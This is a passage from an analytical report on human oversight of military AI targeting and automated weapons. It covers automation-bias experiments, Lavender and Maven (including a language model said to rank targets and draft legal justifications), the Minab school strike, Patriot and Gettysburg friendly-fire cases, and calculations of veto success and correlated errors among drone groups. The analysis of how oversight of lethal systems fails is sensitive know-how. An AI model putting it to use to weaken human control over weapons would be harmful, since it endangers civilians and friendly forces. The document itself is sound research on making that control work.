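The paper's figures probably overstate algorithm aversion, because many of the rejections they include came from people who were already right and had nothing to change. The paper reports that cadets rejected right advice in 44.4 percent of rounds and the public in 45.1 percent, which is about nine in ten of the rounds in which the advice was right. But the researchers counted advice as followed only if the participant changed an answer, and their totals are about the size one would expect if they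 also counted rounds in which the advice agreed with the first answer as rejections.

The lower rate of automation bias among cadets is better supported, though its cause is unclear. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training and education about AI explain it, but acknowledge that they cannot prove this. The cadets were also much better at the task, with 77 percent correct in practice against 52 percent for the public, but the difference in automation bias remained after adjustment for practice scores. The cadets also came from a single country and took the survey three years after the public did, when far more people had used AI.

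The cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested as when they described it as still in training (8.5 percent against 4.6). The description made almost no difference for the public.

Neither experiment isolates the effect of the shorter time limit. The harder rounds cut the limit from 10 seconds to 7, but they also hid one of the aircraft's features completely and always came after the easier rounds. A change in behaviour could have come from the shorter limit, the hidden feature or tiredness. The comparison between cadets and the public used only the easier rounds.

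### An experiment with random advice

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found that people often followed bad advice from a robot. The 558 participants, 135 students in a laboratory and 423 people online, played the operator of an armed drone. In each of 12 rounds, they saw eight aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds each, every one marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians. One photograph then returned without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot, in the room or on a screen, agreed or disagreed at random. The participant could then change the identification before choosing whether to fire a missile.

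The robot disagreed with participants in half of the rounds. In those rounds, the students changed their identification 58 percent of the time and the online participants 67 percent. The students' accuracy in those rounds fell from 72.1 to 53.8 percent, and the online participants' from 65.0 to 41.3 percent. When the robot agreed, people almost always kept their answer, so the loss in accuracy across all rounds was about half as large.

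The participants had good reason to be cautious, because the robot had told them it could make mistakes and the researchers had shown them pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike. They were more willing to change their answer from "enemies" to "civilians" than the reverse, so bad advice was more likely to cancel a strike than to cause one.

Holbrook and colleagues let participants take as long as they liked to answer, but the participants could not check the advice because the symbol was no longer visible. They say the task was not meant to resemble real military identification, and the participants were not trained operators.

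### An experiment with labels on video

*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026), published by the Australian Army Research Centre, tested trainee officers who could see the scene for themselves. They played the gunner of a remote-controlled weapon covering colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. They watched clips of about 20 seconds in which someone appeared with either a weapon or a harmless object (a camera or a phone). The screen showed a correct simulated AI label, an incorrect one or none.

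The first group, 54 trainees, saw clear footage and made the correct decision 77.6 percent of the time. The labels made no significant difference. The researchers suspected that the scenes were too easy to interpret, so they darkened and blurred the footage for a second group of 27. Accuracy fell to 69.4 percent, but the labels still had no significant effect.

The experiment could easily have missed a moderate influence, because the second group made only 324 decisions, spread over three kinds of label and two sets of clips. Many trainees also said they stopped trusting the labels after noticing the first mistake. They would have noticed one quickly, because a third of the clips had a wrong label.

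The trainees had the most difficulty with an oddly shaped camera. For a man in military clothing with a wrong label, the estimated chance of a correct decision was 94 percent if he held a rifle and 32 percent if he held the camera, so about two in three trainees would have shot the man with the camera. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues nevertheless describe the trainees as hesitant to shoot. They base this on two figures for the clear footage, which they interpret as 96 percent correct decisions when trainees should have held fire and 69 percent when they should have shot. But the figures fit the overall accuracy only if 96 percent of decisions to hold fire were right and 69 percent of decisions to shoot were right. On that reading, almost a third of the shots were at people without a weapon.

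### Why the results differ

| Study | Evidence during the decision | Time to decide | Effect of advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Kahn | Picture with features partly or fully hidden | 10 or 7 seconds | 23% changed their answer after right or wrong advice |
| Kahn and colleagues | Picture with features partly hidden | Probably 10 seconds | 8% of cadets and 18% of the public followed wrong advice |
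| Holbrook and colleagues | Memory of a symbol shown for 0.65 seconds | No limit | 58–67% changed their answer when the robot disagreed |
| Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues | Video of the person | About 20 seconds | No significant effect |

People relied on advice most when they had the least evidence of their own, both across the studies and within some of them. In the laboratory version of the robot experiment, students who changed their answer had initially been 49 percent confident on average, while those who kept it had been 66 percent confident. In the nine-country survey, people who got every practice round wrong changed their answers after AI advice more than 25 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for those who got every round right.

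The studies also differed in who took part, how the advice arrived and how often participants could detect the adviser's mistakes, so the comparison across them is only suggestive. In three of the four, participants committed to an answer before receiving advice, but software that proposes targets normally gives its answer first. This may make its mistakes harder to correct, as with the Patriot operators whom early misleading information influenced most.

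None of the four studies isolates the effect of time. An experiment that did would give similar people the same pictures and the same mixture of right and wrong advice, and vary only the time limit, for example 5, 20 or 60 seconds. It would also need two versions, one in which a longer look reveals something useful and one in which it does not. Comparing them would show whether extra time helps by itself or only because people use it to find evidence.

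### Lavender in Gaza

Lavender is an Israeli program that searches databases for people in Gaza who may belong to armed groups. In April 2024 the news site +972 Magazine cited unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who said they often spent about 20 seconds on each person Lavender marked, mainly to check that the person was male, although they knew that roughly one marking in ten was wrong. The Israeli military rejected this account and said that its analysts examine each target independently.

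If the officers' account is accurate, a reviewer could approve 180 people an hour, about 18 of them by mistake. Checking a person's sex would catch women marked in error but not male civilians. Spending five minutes on that check instead of 20 seconds would catch no more mistakes. To identify a male civilian, the reviewer would need other evidence, such as who had been using his telephone.

Kahn and colleagues call the report that operators had only seconds to approve a recommendation "likely incorrect". They cite a *Washington Post* investigation from December 2024 and argue that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that Israeli commanders were willing to accept. They make this argument in a footnote and don't set out the evidence.

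The two explanations are compatible. The confidence commanders demand determines how many wrong names reach the reviewers, and the quality of the review determines how many of those names are approved. If commanders accepted a list in which 20 percent of the names were wrong instead of 10, an officer spending 20 seconds on each name would approve up to 36 wrong names an hour instead of 18. Records of how long officers spent on each name, and how many they rejected, could settle the dispute, but Israel has not published any.

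### Maven in the war with Iran

The Maven Smart System, built by the American company Palantir, combines satellite images, drone video, radar data and intercepted signals on one screen. According to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026), the system also classifies targets and recommends weapons, and the language model Claude helps rank targets and drafts a legal justification for each strike. Staff who receive a target with a weapon and legal justification already attached have less to write, and may find it harder to notice when the underlying facts are wrong.

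American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, which began on 28 February 2026. Maven produced hundreds of strike coordinates in that time. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads U.S. Central Command, said that people kept final authority over what to attack and when. His statement does not specify how long they spent on each decision or what information they had.

Military Times puts Maven's accuracy in identifying objects at roughly 60 percent. This figure does not separate missed targets from false ones, and identifying objects is a different task from checking whether a building at known coordinates is still military.

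### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The death toll is disputed. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. In March, Military Times reported at least 168, citing UN and Iranian officials, and a later UN mission counted 157, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

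The school building in Minab stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had once been inside its perimeter. A wall appeared between them sometime between 2013 and 2016, and the school later had its own website. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026) reports that satellite images showed separate entrances, a playground and sports markings. An intelligence analyst noticed some of the changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as military.

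The Pentagon has not released its investigation. Officials involved in it described a series of preventable failures to the Los Angeles Times. They said the administration's demand for an overwhelming first assault had shortened the time for finalising targets, and the units responsible for protecting civilians had lost staff and never reviewed the site. They also blamed overreliance on AI. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* adds that some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that identifying such deficiencies is not its responsibility and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

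These reports corroborate one another less than they appear to. Both Indian newspapers summarise a Bloomberg investigation, and their details match the Los Angeles Times account so closely that all three probably rely on the same interviews with unnamed officials.

AI's role in the strike is also unresolved. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the school site as a target. The New Indian Express notes that the available reporting does not establish that an AI system decided to attack it. David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. Former military officials blamed people rather than AI, because people had supplied the outdated data. These statements could all be true, since software can pass on a human mistake that another person then approves.

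If the officials are right about what staff expected of Maven, the strike involved the second kind of automation bias, in which people fail to act because the machine gave no alert. The experiments described above tested the first kind, in which people follow wrong advice, and Kahn and colleagues say their design could not measure failures to act. The four studies may therefore provide no evidence about the error involved in the best-documented recent disaster.

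More time would have helped only if someone had used it to check sources outside the targeting database. A reviewer who reread the old entry for an hour would still have seen a military site, but a recent satellite image or a search for the school's website could have raised doubts within minutes. The building was not moving, and no missile was coming from it. According to the officials, the deadline came from the order for a large first assault, so the people who gave that order could have allowed more time.

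Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The Minab case supports this warning even if Maven played no part in choosing the school, because approval by a person relying on the same outdated record would have offered little protection.

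### Where the saved time goes

Decision-support software could give people more time to check each target by taking over slow clerical work, which is one argument for using it. But a force could instead use the time saved to carry out more strikes or employ fewer people.

In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, 20 analysts each work eight hours a day. Each target takes 45 minutes of collecting information and 15 minutes of checking, and software cuts the collecting to 5 minutes. Five percent of proposed targets are wrong. A 15-minute check catches 60 percent of these mistakes, and a 55-minute check catches 90 percent.

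| Use of the saved time | Analysts | Targets reviewed a day | Checking per target | Wrong targets approved a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the software | 20 | 160 | 15 minutes | 3.2 |
| More checking | 20 | 160 | 55 minutes | 0.8 |
| More strikes | 20 | 480 | 15 minutes | 9.6 |
| Fewer analysts | 7 | 160 | 15 minutes | 3.2 |

The same software can cut the number of wrong strikes by three-quarters or triple it, depending on how the force uses the saved time.

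The available American evidence points mostly to more strikes and fewer staff. Before the war with Iran, the army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven with 20 people and, according to Kahn and colleagues, performed about as well as a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq. During the war, Maven helped the military strike over 1,000 targets in a day. If the officials who described the Minab investigation are right, the time for finalising targets shrank during preparations for those strikes, and the staff responsible for protecting civilians had already been cut, contrary to what supporters of the software would predict.

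More thorough checking would have been feasible. An extra hour of review for each of 1,000 targets comes to 1,000 hours, or 125 eight-hour shifts, which about one-sixteenth of the old targeting cell's staff could work in one day.

This evidence doesn't prove that Maven reduced checking. An administration that wanted an overwhelming assault might have ordered it without the software, and staff working by hand would then have had even less time for each target. Over the first 38 days, American forces also struck far fewer targets a day than the 5,000 that Maven could reportedly handle, so some of its capacity may have gone into review. After the deadly Minab strike, Palantir built tools to re-examine the intelligence behind targets and flag inconsistencies that people may have missed, according to a Bloomberg source cited by Hindustan Times. These tools would be an example of automation used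 for checking.

An outsider would need to know how many minutes staff spent on each target before and after they received the software, which sources they consulted, and how many proposals they rejected to test the argument properly. No armed force appears to have published this information. The rejection rate alone would not be enough, because it falls both when the proposals improve and when reviewers stop checking them.

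## Human supervision of systems that fire unless stopped

A system with a human on the loop doesn't wait for approval, so its supervisor can prevent a mistake only within the veto window.

To stop a wrong engagement, the supervisor must notice the signal, see that the target is wrong, decide to intervene, and send a command that reaches the weapon in time. Suppose the window is 10 seconds. The supervisor takes 3 seconds to turn to the right screen, 5 to check the target, and 1.5 to decide and press the button. If the command then takes another second to reach the weapon, it arrives half a second too late.

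### The chance of stopping a wrong engagement

Each step depends on the one before, so the chances multiply:

chance of stopping it = chance of noticing it × chance of seeing that it is wrong, once noticed × chance of stopping it in time, once seen to be wrong

The last term covers both deciding and sending the command. If the three terms were, for illustration, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, their product would be 0.27, so a supervisor who notices nearly everything would still fail to stop almost three in four wrong engagements.

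A longer window mainly raises the last term, the chance that the supervisor acts in time. Even if the supervisor always acted in time, the result would be only 0.54, because the supervisor would still mistake four in ten of the wrong targets they noticed for correct ones. A second sensor that raised the middle term from 0.6 to 0.9 would raise the result from 0.27 to 0.41 without a longer window.

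Supervisors also stop some correct engagements. Suppose the system signals 100 engagements, 5 of them wrong, and the supervisor stops 27 percent of the wrong ones and 2 percent of the correct ones. On average, this prevents 1.35 mistakes and lets 1.9 real threats through. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

Adding machines gives the supervisor more mistakes to catch and less attention for each. Suppose one machine signals one wrong engagement a month, and its supervisor fails to stop an average of 0.73 a month. With ten machines, the chance of noticing a wrong engagement might fall to 0.5 and the chance of acting in time to 0.3. The supervisor would then stop only 9 percent, and 9.1 wrong engagements a month would go ahead, more than twelve times as many as with one machine.

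### How many machines one person can handle

Robotics researchers call the number of machines one person can operate at once the fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, estimate it from the neglect time, which is how long a machine can work well unattended, and from the attention it needs after that:

fan-out = neglect time / attention time + 1

If a machine can work alone for 60 seconds and then needs 10 seconds of attention, one person can handle seven machines. While the first machine works alone, the operator spends 10 seconds on each of the other six and returns to the first just as it needs attention again.

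This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that the operator moves between machines instantly and that no machine has to wait. Mary Cummings and colleagues later added the time machines spend waiting for the operator. Goodrich and colleagues added the time spent switching, since an operator who returns to a machine must first work out what it has been doing. A simplified version adds both to the attention time. If waiting and switching take 5 seconds each, the estimate drops from seven machines to 60/20 + 1, or four.

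Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, distinguish how long a machine can keep acting from how long an operator would want to leave it alone. These times can be very different for a weapon. A drone may be able to search a road for an hour, but that doesn't justify leaving it unwatched for that long. Crandall and Cummings (2007) assume that the machines work on independent tasks. If the machines coordinate, a problem with one can change how soon the others need attention, so none of them has a fixed neglect time.

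More recently, *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) introduced a model and reported that it is more accurate than the usual ones based on neglect time. Armed forces have published little on how often one person supervising many drones catches a mistake. In the Ukrainian system for cargo drones described earlier, the operator flies each drone by hand in the final minutes, so one person cannot handle two drones that arrive together.

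Fan-out is also the wrong measure of how many weapons one person can supervise with a veto. It was developed for robots that become less useful when nobody attends to them, but a weapon with a human on the loop fires unless that person stops it.

Averages are particularly misleading when alerts arrive together. Suppose ten air-defence systems each signal an engagement every 10 minutes on average, and each signal takes 10 seconds to check. According to the formula, one person could supervise 60 such systems (590/10 + 1), and a supervisor with ten is busy only a sixth of the time. But if signals arrive at random and the veto window is 15 seconds, about one in twelve comes so soon after another that the supervisor can't finish checking it before the window closes.

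Then an attack begins and all ten systems signal at once. The supervisor finishes the first check after 10 seconds but would finish the second only after 20, which is too late, so the other nine systems fire unchecked. The quiet hours before the attack don't help, because the supervisor can't store unused attention for later. In simulations, teams of operators with spare capacity did better than teams working near their limit, which supports staffing for the busiest minute.

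### Watching for rare mistakes

Long quiet periods also make people worse at noticing rare events. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to spend two hours watching a pointer move round a dial in small steps and to report the rare occasions when it jumped twice as far. They missed about one jump in six in the first half-hour and more than one in four after that. A supervisor whose system is nearly always right has a similar but more complicated job.

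People can also see everything on a screen and not understand it. Situation awareness means knowing what is around, what it signifies and what is likely to happen next. In 1995 Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris had people make navigation decisions with varying amounts of help from a program, which then failed. Those who had relied on full automation took in the basic facts about as well as the others, but they understood them less well and took longer to decide for themselves. In the terms used above, automation did not change the chance of noticing but lowered the chances of completing the later steps. Neither experiment involved weapons or trained crews.

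### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The best-documented failures of supervision happened during the invasion of Iraq, when American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in eleven days, killing three airmen.

The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the inquiry. A Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when its display showed the Tornado, which had just begun its descent, as an anti-radiation missile (a weapon that homes in on radars) heading straight for the battery. The crew queried the aircraft's IFF (identification friend or foe), a device that answers a radio signal with a code. It got no answer and fired in self-defence.

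Several things had gone wrong before the crew saw the symbol:

- The software's description of an anti-radiation missile covered models from all over the world, and was so broad that an aircraft coming in to land could fit it.
- The Tornado's encrypted IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not show.
- The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler IFF signal that all coalition aircraft used.
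- Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it reached its headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery.

The inquiry calls the battery's operation "autonomous", but this refers to its separation from headquarters. People launched the missile.

The crew had about one minute. They had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, with little training in recognising false alarms. The inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Haste therefore mattered, but the inquiry did not estimate how long the crew would have needed to wait, and waiting could have killed them if the missile had been real.

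*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the American investigation attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's IFF and found that the Patriot crew had followed its rules. The British inquiry agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but listed those rules among the causes. The British conclusion seems more useful, since another crew following the same rules would probably have fired too.

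Two days later, an American F-16 pilot learned that a radar was targeting him, assumed it was Iraqi, and fired at what turned out to be a Patriot battery. A reporter with the battery, quoted in the AI Incident Database, said the incoming missiles that operators saw on their screens sometimes did not exist. A battery in Jordan had trouble with false missile tracks before the invasion, but nobody told the units in Kuwait.

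The second shootdown came on 2 April near Karbala. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports U.S. Central Command's findings. One battery mistook a Navy F/A-18 Hornet for an Iraqi missile and told the air defence command centre, which also recorded it as a missile. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was aimed at it. The reports made everyone "increasingly confident", and the centre ordered the launch of two missiles, which killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

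The second report should have added little confidence, because both batteries used the same kind of radar and software and could easily make the same mistake. The findings did not explain why a jet looked like a much faster missile.

*Army of None* (2018), a book on autonomous weapons, gives a different account of the launch, in which the battery was in auto-fire mode with its launchers on standby. When the crew followed an order to ready the launchers, the system fired immediately. If this account is right, the crew removed the last barrier to firing without separately deciding to shoot.

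### Two errors in 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance and judged its missile defence a substantial success. Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, destroying eight and probably the ninth.

In the same 30 days, coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights, so the Patriots wrongly shot down about one aircraft per 20,500 flights. That is a very low false positive rate, but because there were only nine real missiles, 2 of the 11 engagements were wrong, a precision of 82 percent. If Iraq had fired 200 such missiles and the Patriots had engaged them all, the same two mistakes would have been about 1 percent of engagements.

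Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic, and its operators had learned to trust the software. The board thought this was necessary for heavy missile attacks, but Iraq's attacks were light, averaging about one engagement every three days, and the sky was full of friendly aircraft. The board therefore recommended more operator control. It also criticised the encrypted identification friend or foe (IFF) system, which was already known from exercises to perform poorly, and the weak exchange of data between batteries, ships and radar aircraft. More control would have been of limited use to operators who could see only their own battery's picture.

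John Hawley, an Army psychologist with 35 years of Patriot experience, blames the way the Army combined people with automation. In *Patriot Wars*, published by the Washington think tank CNAS, he argues that a poorly trained crew turns an automated system into a "de facto fully automated system". Breaking Defense, which quotes him, calls the result an "illusion of human judgment". His description only partly fits the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado. The inquiry found the crew fully trained, but the training had prepared it for a different war.

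### USS Gettysburg

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the American cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two Navy Super Hornets over the Red Sea. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* and Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describe the Navy's investigation. Houthi forces in Yemen had been attacking the carrier Harry S. Truman and its escorts with drones and cruise missiles. The cruiser's crew mistook the returning jets for cruise missiles, and the captain decided to fire. The first jet's crew ejected before the missile hit. The second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the other jet.

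The ship used Aegis, the same combat system USS Vincennes had in 1988. Its IFF had been failing intermittently, and the people on watch did not know. Link 16, the data link that shares aircraft positions, had been down for about three hours that evening. The ship had also restricted its radar while a helicopter landed, until shortly before the engagements. The crew believed that all friendly aircraft were back on the carrier, so they labelled the two jets "unknown".

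The events that followed were close to a test of the veto. At about the time of the first launch, a legal officer on the strike group's staff noticed friendly symbols on a supposed cruise missile, and somebody called "Stop shooting at us" over the radio. People had therefore recognized the mistake, but the battle watch captain, who could have ordered a halt, did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes. The ship had fired both missiles within about a minute. It also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

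The investigators faulted the captain most. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s* (2025) quotes their conclusion that his decision was "neither reasonable nor prudent", given all the information available to the ship. They also criticised the crew for trusting too much in what the ship's systems displayed. The Navy relieved the captain in January 2025.

Equipment and preparation were a large part of the problem. The cruiser had spent only 7 of the previous 45 days with the strike group, and the Navy later found the IFF software problem on other ships. The Navy has since spent over $55 million correcting faults in Aegis. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) mentions only training, teamwork and the failure of other crew members to challenge the captain, and omits that the ship's identification equipment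 was broken.

CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* contrasts the Army's policies for Patriot with the Navy's for Aegis. Policy may well affect how much crews trust a machine, but it is hard to treat the Navy's approach as the solution after the Aegis cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down a US Navy F/A-18 in 2024.

### Kuwait, March 2026

The confirmed friendly-fire case from 2026 is less relevant than it first seemed. On 2 March, during the war with Iran, three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait, and all six crew members ejected safely. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defences, a term that suggested missile batteries. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* presented the case as a warning about AI.

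The Wall Street Journal reported that the pilot of a Kuwaiti F/A-18 had fired three missiles at the three US F-15Es, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump Humiliated by Allied Pilot* (2026). The Journal relied on unnamed sources. Central Command declined to comment, and Reuters could not verify the story, according to Zougla.gr's *Μαχητικό αεροσκάφος του Κουβέιτ κατέρριψε κατά λάθος τα τρία F-15 των ΗΠΑ*. Congressional data summarised by Valduga (2026) in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* confirm that it was friendly fire. If the Journal is right, a person chose the targets and fired, and the case has little to do with supervising machines.

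| Aircraft | Mistaken for | Who or what decided to fire | What might have revealed the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | Anti-radiation missile | Battery crew, following the software's label | A longer look, or the missing IFF codes |
| Hornet, 2003 | Ballistic missile | Command centre, or the system in auto-fire mode | A different kind of sensor |
| Super Hornet, 2024 | Cruise missile | Ship's captain | Working IFF and data link |
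| Three F-15Es, 2026 | Unclear | Reportedly a Kuwaiti pilot | Unclear |

In most of these accounts, people ordered or approved the launch. Only the *Army of None* version of the Hornet case describes a machine firing by itself while people failed to prevent it. The cases are therefore better evidence about people who trust what a machine shows them than about how well a veto works. A supervisor who only has a veto would see the same information, usually with less time to assess it.

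### Is the supervisor's role only nominal?

Critics argue that supervision of this kind is mostly nominal, a complaint summarised in the title of *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air defence operators. Patriot's manufacturer describes the system as automated with a human override, according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, but an override does not protect anyone if the operator has no reason to use it. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that the conditions for oversight are "largely fixed" once a system is in service, because problems such as opacity come from its design. *Machine Failing* (2024) traces some military accidents to software projects in which developers get feedback from operators only in final testing, when it is too late to change a confusing display.

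The critics are mostly right about single engagements. A supervisor who has only seconds to intervene and sees only the machine's own data is unlikely to catch a mistake. But a supervisor may also be responsible for shutting down a system that keeps making mistakes. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) examines how much damage a failing weapon could do before people regain control or it runs out of ammunition.

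The supervisor with a 27 percent chance of stopping a single wrong engagement looks much better at limiting a series of them. For example, a fault might make a battery with 16 missiles target a friendly aircraft every 30 seconds, when one stop command would shut down the whole battery. If the supervisor has an independent 27 percent chance of stopping each engagement, the battery fires an average of 2.7 missiles before the shutdown. Without a supervisor, it would fire all 16. The chance that the supervisor fails 16 times in a row is less than 1 percent.

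That is the favourable case, because a supervisor's failures are seldom independent. A supervisor who mistakes friendly jets for enemy missiles will probably make the same mistake 30 seconds later. Shutting down can also be dangerous. A drone that stops attacking can fly home, but an air-defence battery that stops during an attack leaves people unprotected, and a supervisor who knows this will hesitate to shut it down.

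An accident with an uncrewed US Navy boat shows another limit of human supervision. On 23 June 2025, a support boat was towing the uncrewed boat out of a harbour in California when the uncrewed boat's engine came on. The uncrewed boat accelerated past the support boat and capsized it. Rescuers recovered the operator, who declined medical attention. DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* reports that the Navy command responsible said the boat had received an "inadvertent command", but did not answer when asked whether a person or a technical fault had sent it. AI Incident Database's *U.S. Navy Unmanned Vessel Reportedly Capsized Support Boat After Receiving Inadvertent Command* lists software failures among the reported causes.

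The accident is relevant even though nobody was supervising an attack, because people expect a boat under tow to do nothing. The Navy halted the exercise immediately after the boat capsized, which prevented another accident that day but came too late to prevent the first.

Weeks later, one drone boat stalled during another test. While officials worked on the software problem, a second boat hit it and ran over its deck, according to The Independent's *The US Navy is spending millions on testing new drone technology*. When several machines operate together, stopping the one that has failed may not be enough, because the others are still moving.

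A shutdown also works only if someone orders it quickly. During the Gettysburg incident, almost five minutes passed without a cease-fire order. In that time, a faulty battery firing one missile every 30 seconds could launch nine or ten.

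## How errors combine within a group of machines

When several machines work together, their errors add up if each machine acts on its own assessment, but can cancel out if the machines compare assessments before any of them fires.

Suppose 100 drones each classify one object and act alone, and each has a 1 percent chance of making a mistake. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that all 100 drones are right is 0.99 to the 100th power, or about 37 percent, so the chance of at least one mistake is about 63 percent.

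If 100 drones each judge one object with a 1 percent chance of error, they make one mistake on average, whether or not their errors are independent. Correlated errors, which several machines tend to make at the same time because they share a cause, change only how the mistakes are spread out. With independent errors, the chance of at least one mistake is 63 percent, and the chance of more than three is only about 2 percent. In the extreme case of correlation, where a shared flaw makes all the drones fail together, the chance of any mistake drops to 1 percent, but all 100 drones then err at once.

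### Voting

Five machines can also examine the same object and vote. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet argued that a majority is more likely to be right than any single member, provided that each member is right more often than not and that their errors are independent. If each machine errs 10 percent of the time, the majority is wrong only when at least three machines err at once:

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.009

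The vote therefore errs in about 0.9 percent of cases. But voting raises the error rate when each machine is usually wrong. If snow raises each machine's error rate to 60 percent, a majority vote is wrong 68 percent of the time with five machines and 98 percent with 101.

A shared flaw limits how far voting can reduce errors. Suppose each machine still errs 10 percent of the time, but half of those errors come from a flaw that makes all five wrong in the same one scene in twenty. The vote is wrong in every such scene, so its error rate cannot fall below 5 percent. The remaining independent errors raise it to 5.1 percent, six times the rate for fully independent machines. Adding 96 machines with the same flaw would only lower it to 5.0 percent.

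A group can also fire as soon as any machine reports a target, or only when all of them do. The table compares these rules for 1,000 objects, of which 50 are valid targets. Each machine has a 10 percent false positive rate and a 10 percent false negative rate. The last column shows the results if all five machines misclassify the same 5 percent of non-targets as targets.

| Rule for firing | False positive rate | False negative rate | Precision, independent errors | Precision, shared flaw |
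|---|---|---|---|---|
| One machine alone | 10% | 10% | 32% | 32% |
| Any one of five | 41% | 0.001% | 11% | 16% |
| Majority of five | 0.9% | 0.9% | 86% | 50% |
| All five | 0.001% | 41% | 99.97% | 38% |

(The two error rates are for independent errors.)

Firing at the first report is the fastest rule but has the lowest precision, because each additional machine adds another chance of a false positive. Drones that search the same area and may each attack alone follow this rule in practice, even if nobody chose it. When the machines share a flaw, waiting for all five to agree does worse than a majority vote, because it still misses 41 percent of the targets and lets the shared mistakes through.

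### Why machines make the same mistakes

Two copies of a recognition program give the same answer to the same image, so the second copy adds no evidence. Programs with different designs can also share mistakes if they were trained on the same pictures. If those pictures include no tractors with a raised loader, every program may mistake one for a missile launcher. Fog or a good decoy can mislead all of the programs even if they were trained on different pictures.

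Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, measured how often image-recognition networks err on the same images. Two networks that are each right 90 percent of the time will agree in being right or wrong on 82 percent of images by pure chance. The measure, Cohen's kappa, subtracts this chance agreement:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means that two networks' errors overlap no more than they would by chance, and 1 means that both networks are right and wrong on exactly the same images. The experiments compared sixteen networks, all trained on the same large collection of photographs, on ordinary photographs and on altered pictures such as outlines and silhouettes. The highest kappa, 0.79, came from two networks of different families, one with 18 layers and the other with 121. If two machines with that kappa each erred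 10 percent of the time, one would be wrong in 81 percent of the cases where the other was wrong, compared with 10 percent if their errors were independent.

People and networks shared far fewer mistakes. On pictures that combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another, the kappa averaged 0.33 between two people but only 0.07 between people and a widely used network. A person who sees the same image may therefore check a network better than a second network would, at least on pictures like these. This advantage disappears when a decoy fools both the person and the network.

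A different kind of program may also help. *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (2023) tested image generators adapted to recognise objects. The generators' error patterns were closer to people's than those of standard networks were. But these generators typically have to test an image against each possible category in turn, which takes much more computing power than a small drone has available.

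### How many independent voters a group contains

A common formula converts correlation into an effective number of independent voters. For *n* machines whose errors have an average correlation of *ρ*, it is

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

Five machines with a correlation of 0.5 count as 1.7 independent voters, and an unlimited number of them would count as only 2.

*Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) studied 17 programs that answer questions about pictures. They belong to eight families, whose members share designs and training data. The correlation between two programs' correctness averaged 0.67 within a family and 0.53 between families. From the whole pattern of correlations, Bugaud estimated that the 17 programs were worth only 2.5 to 3.6 independent voters, depending on the set of questions. On the main set, a vote weighted by each program's accuracy was right 86.7 percent of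 the time, compared with 86.3 percent for the best program alone. In 2.5 percent of cases, the best program was right and the others outvoted it.

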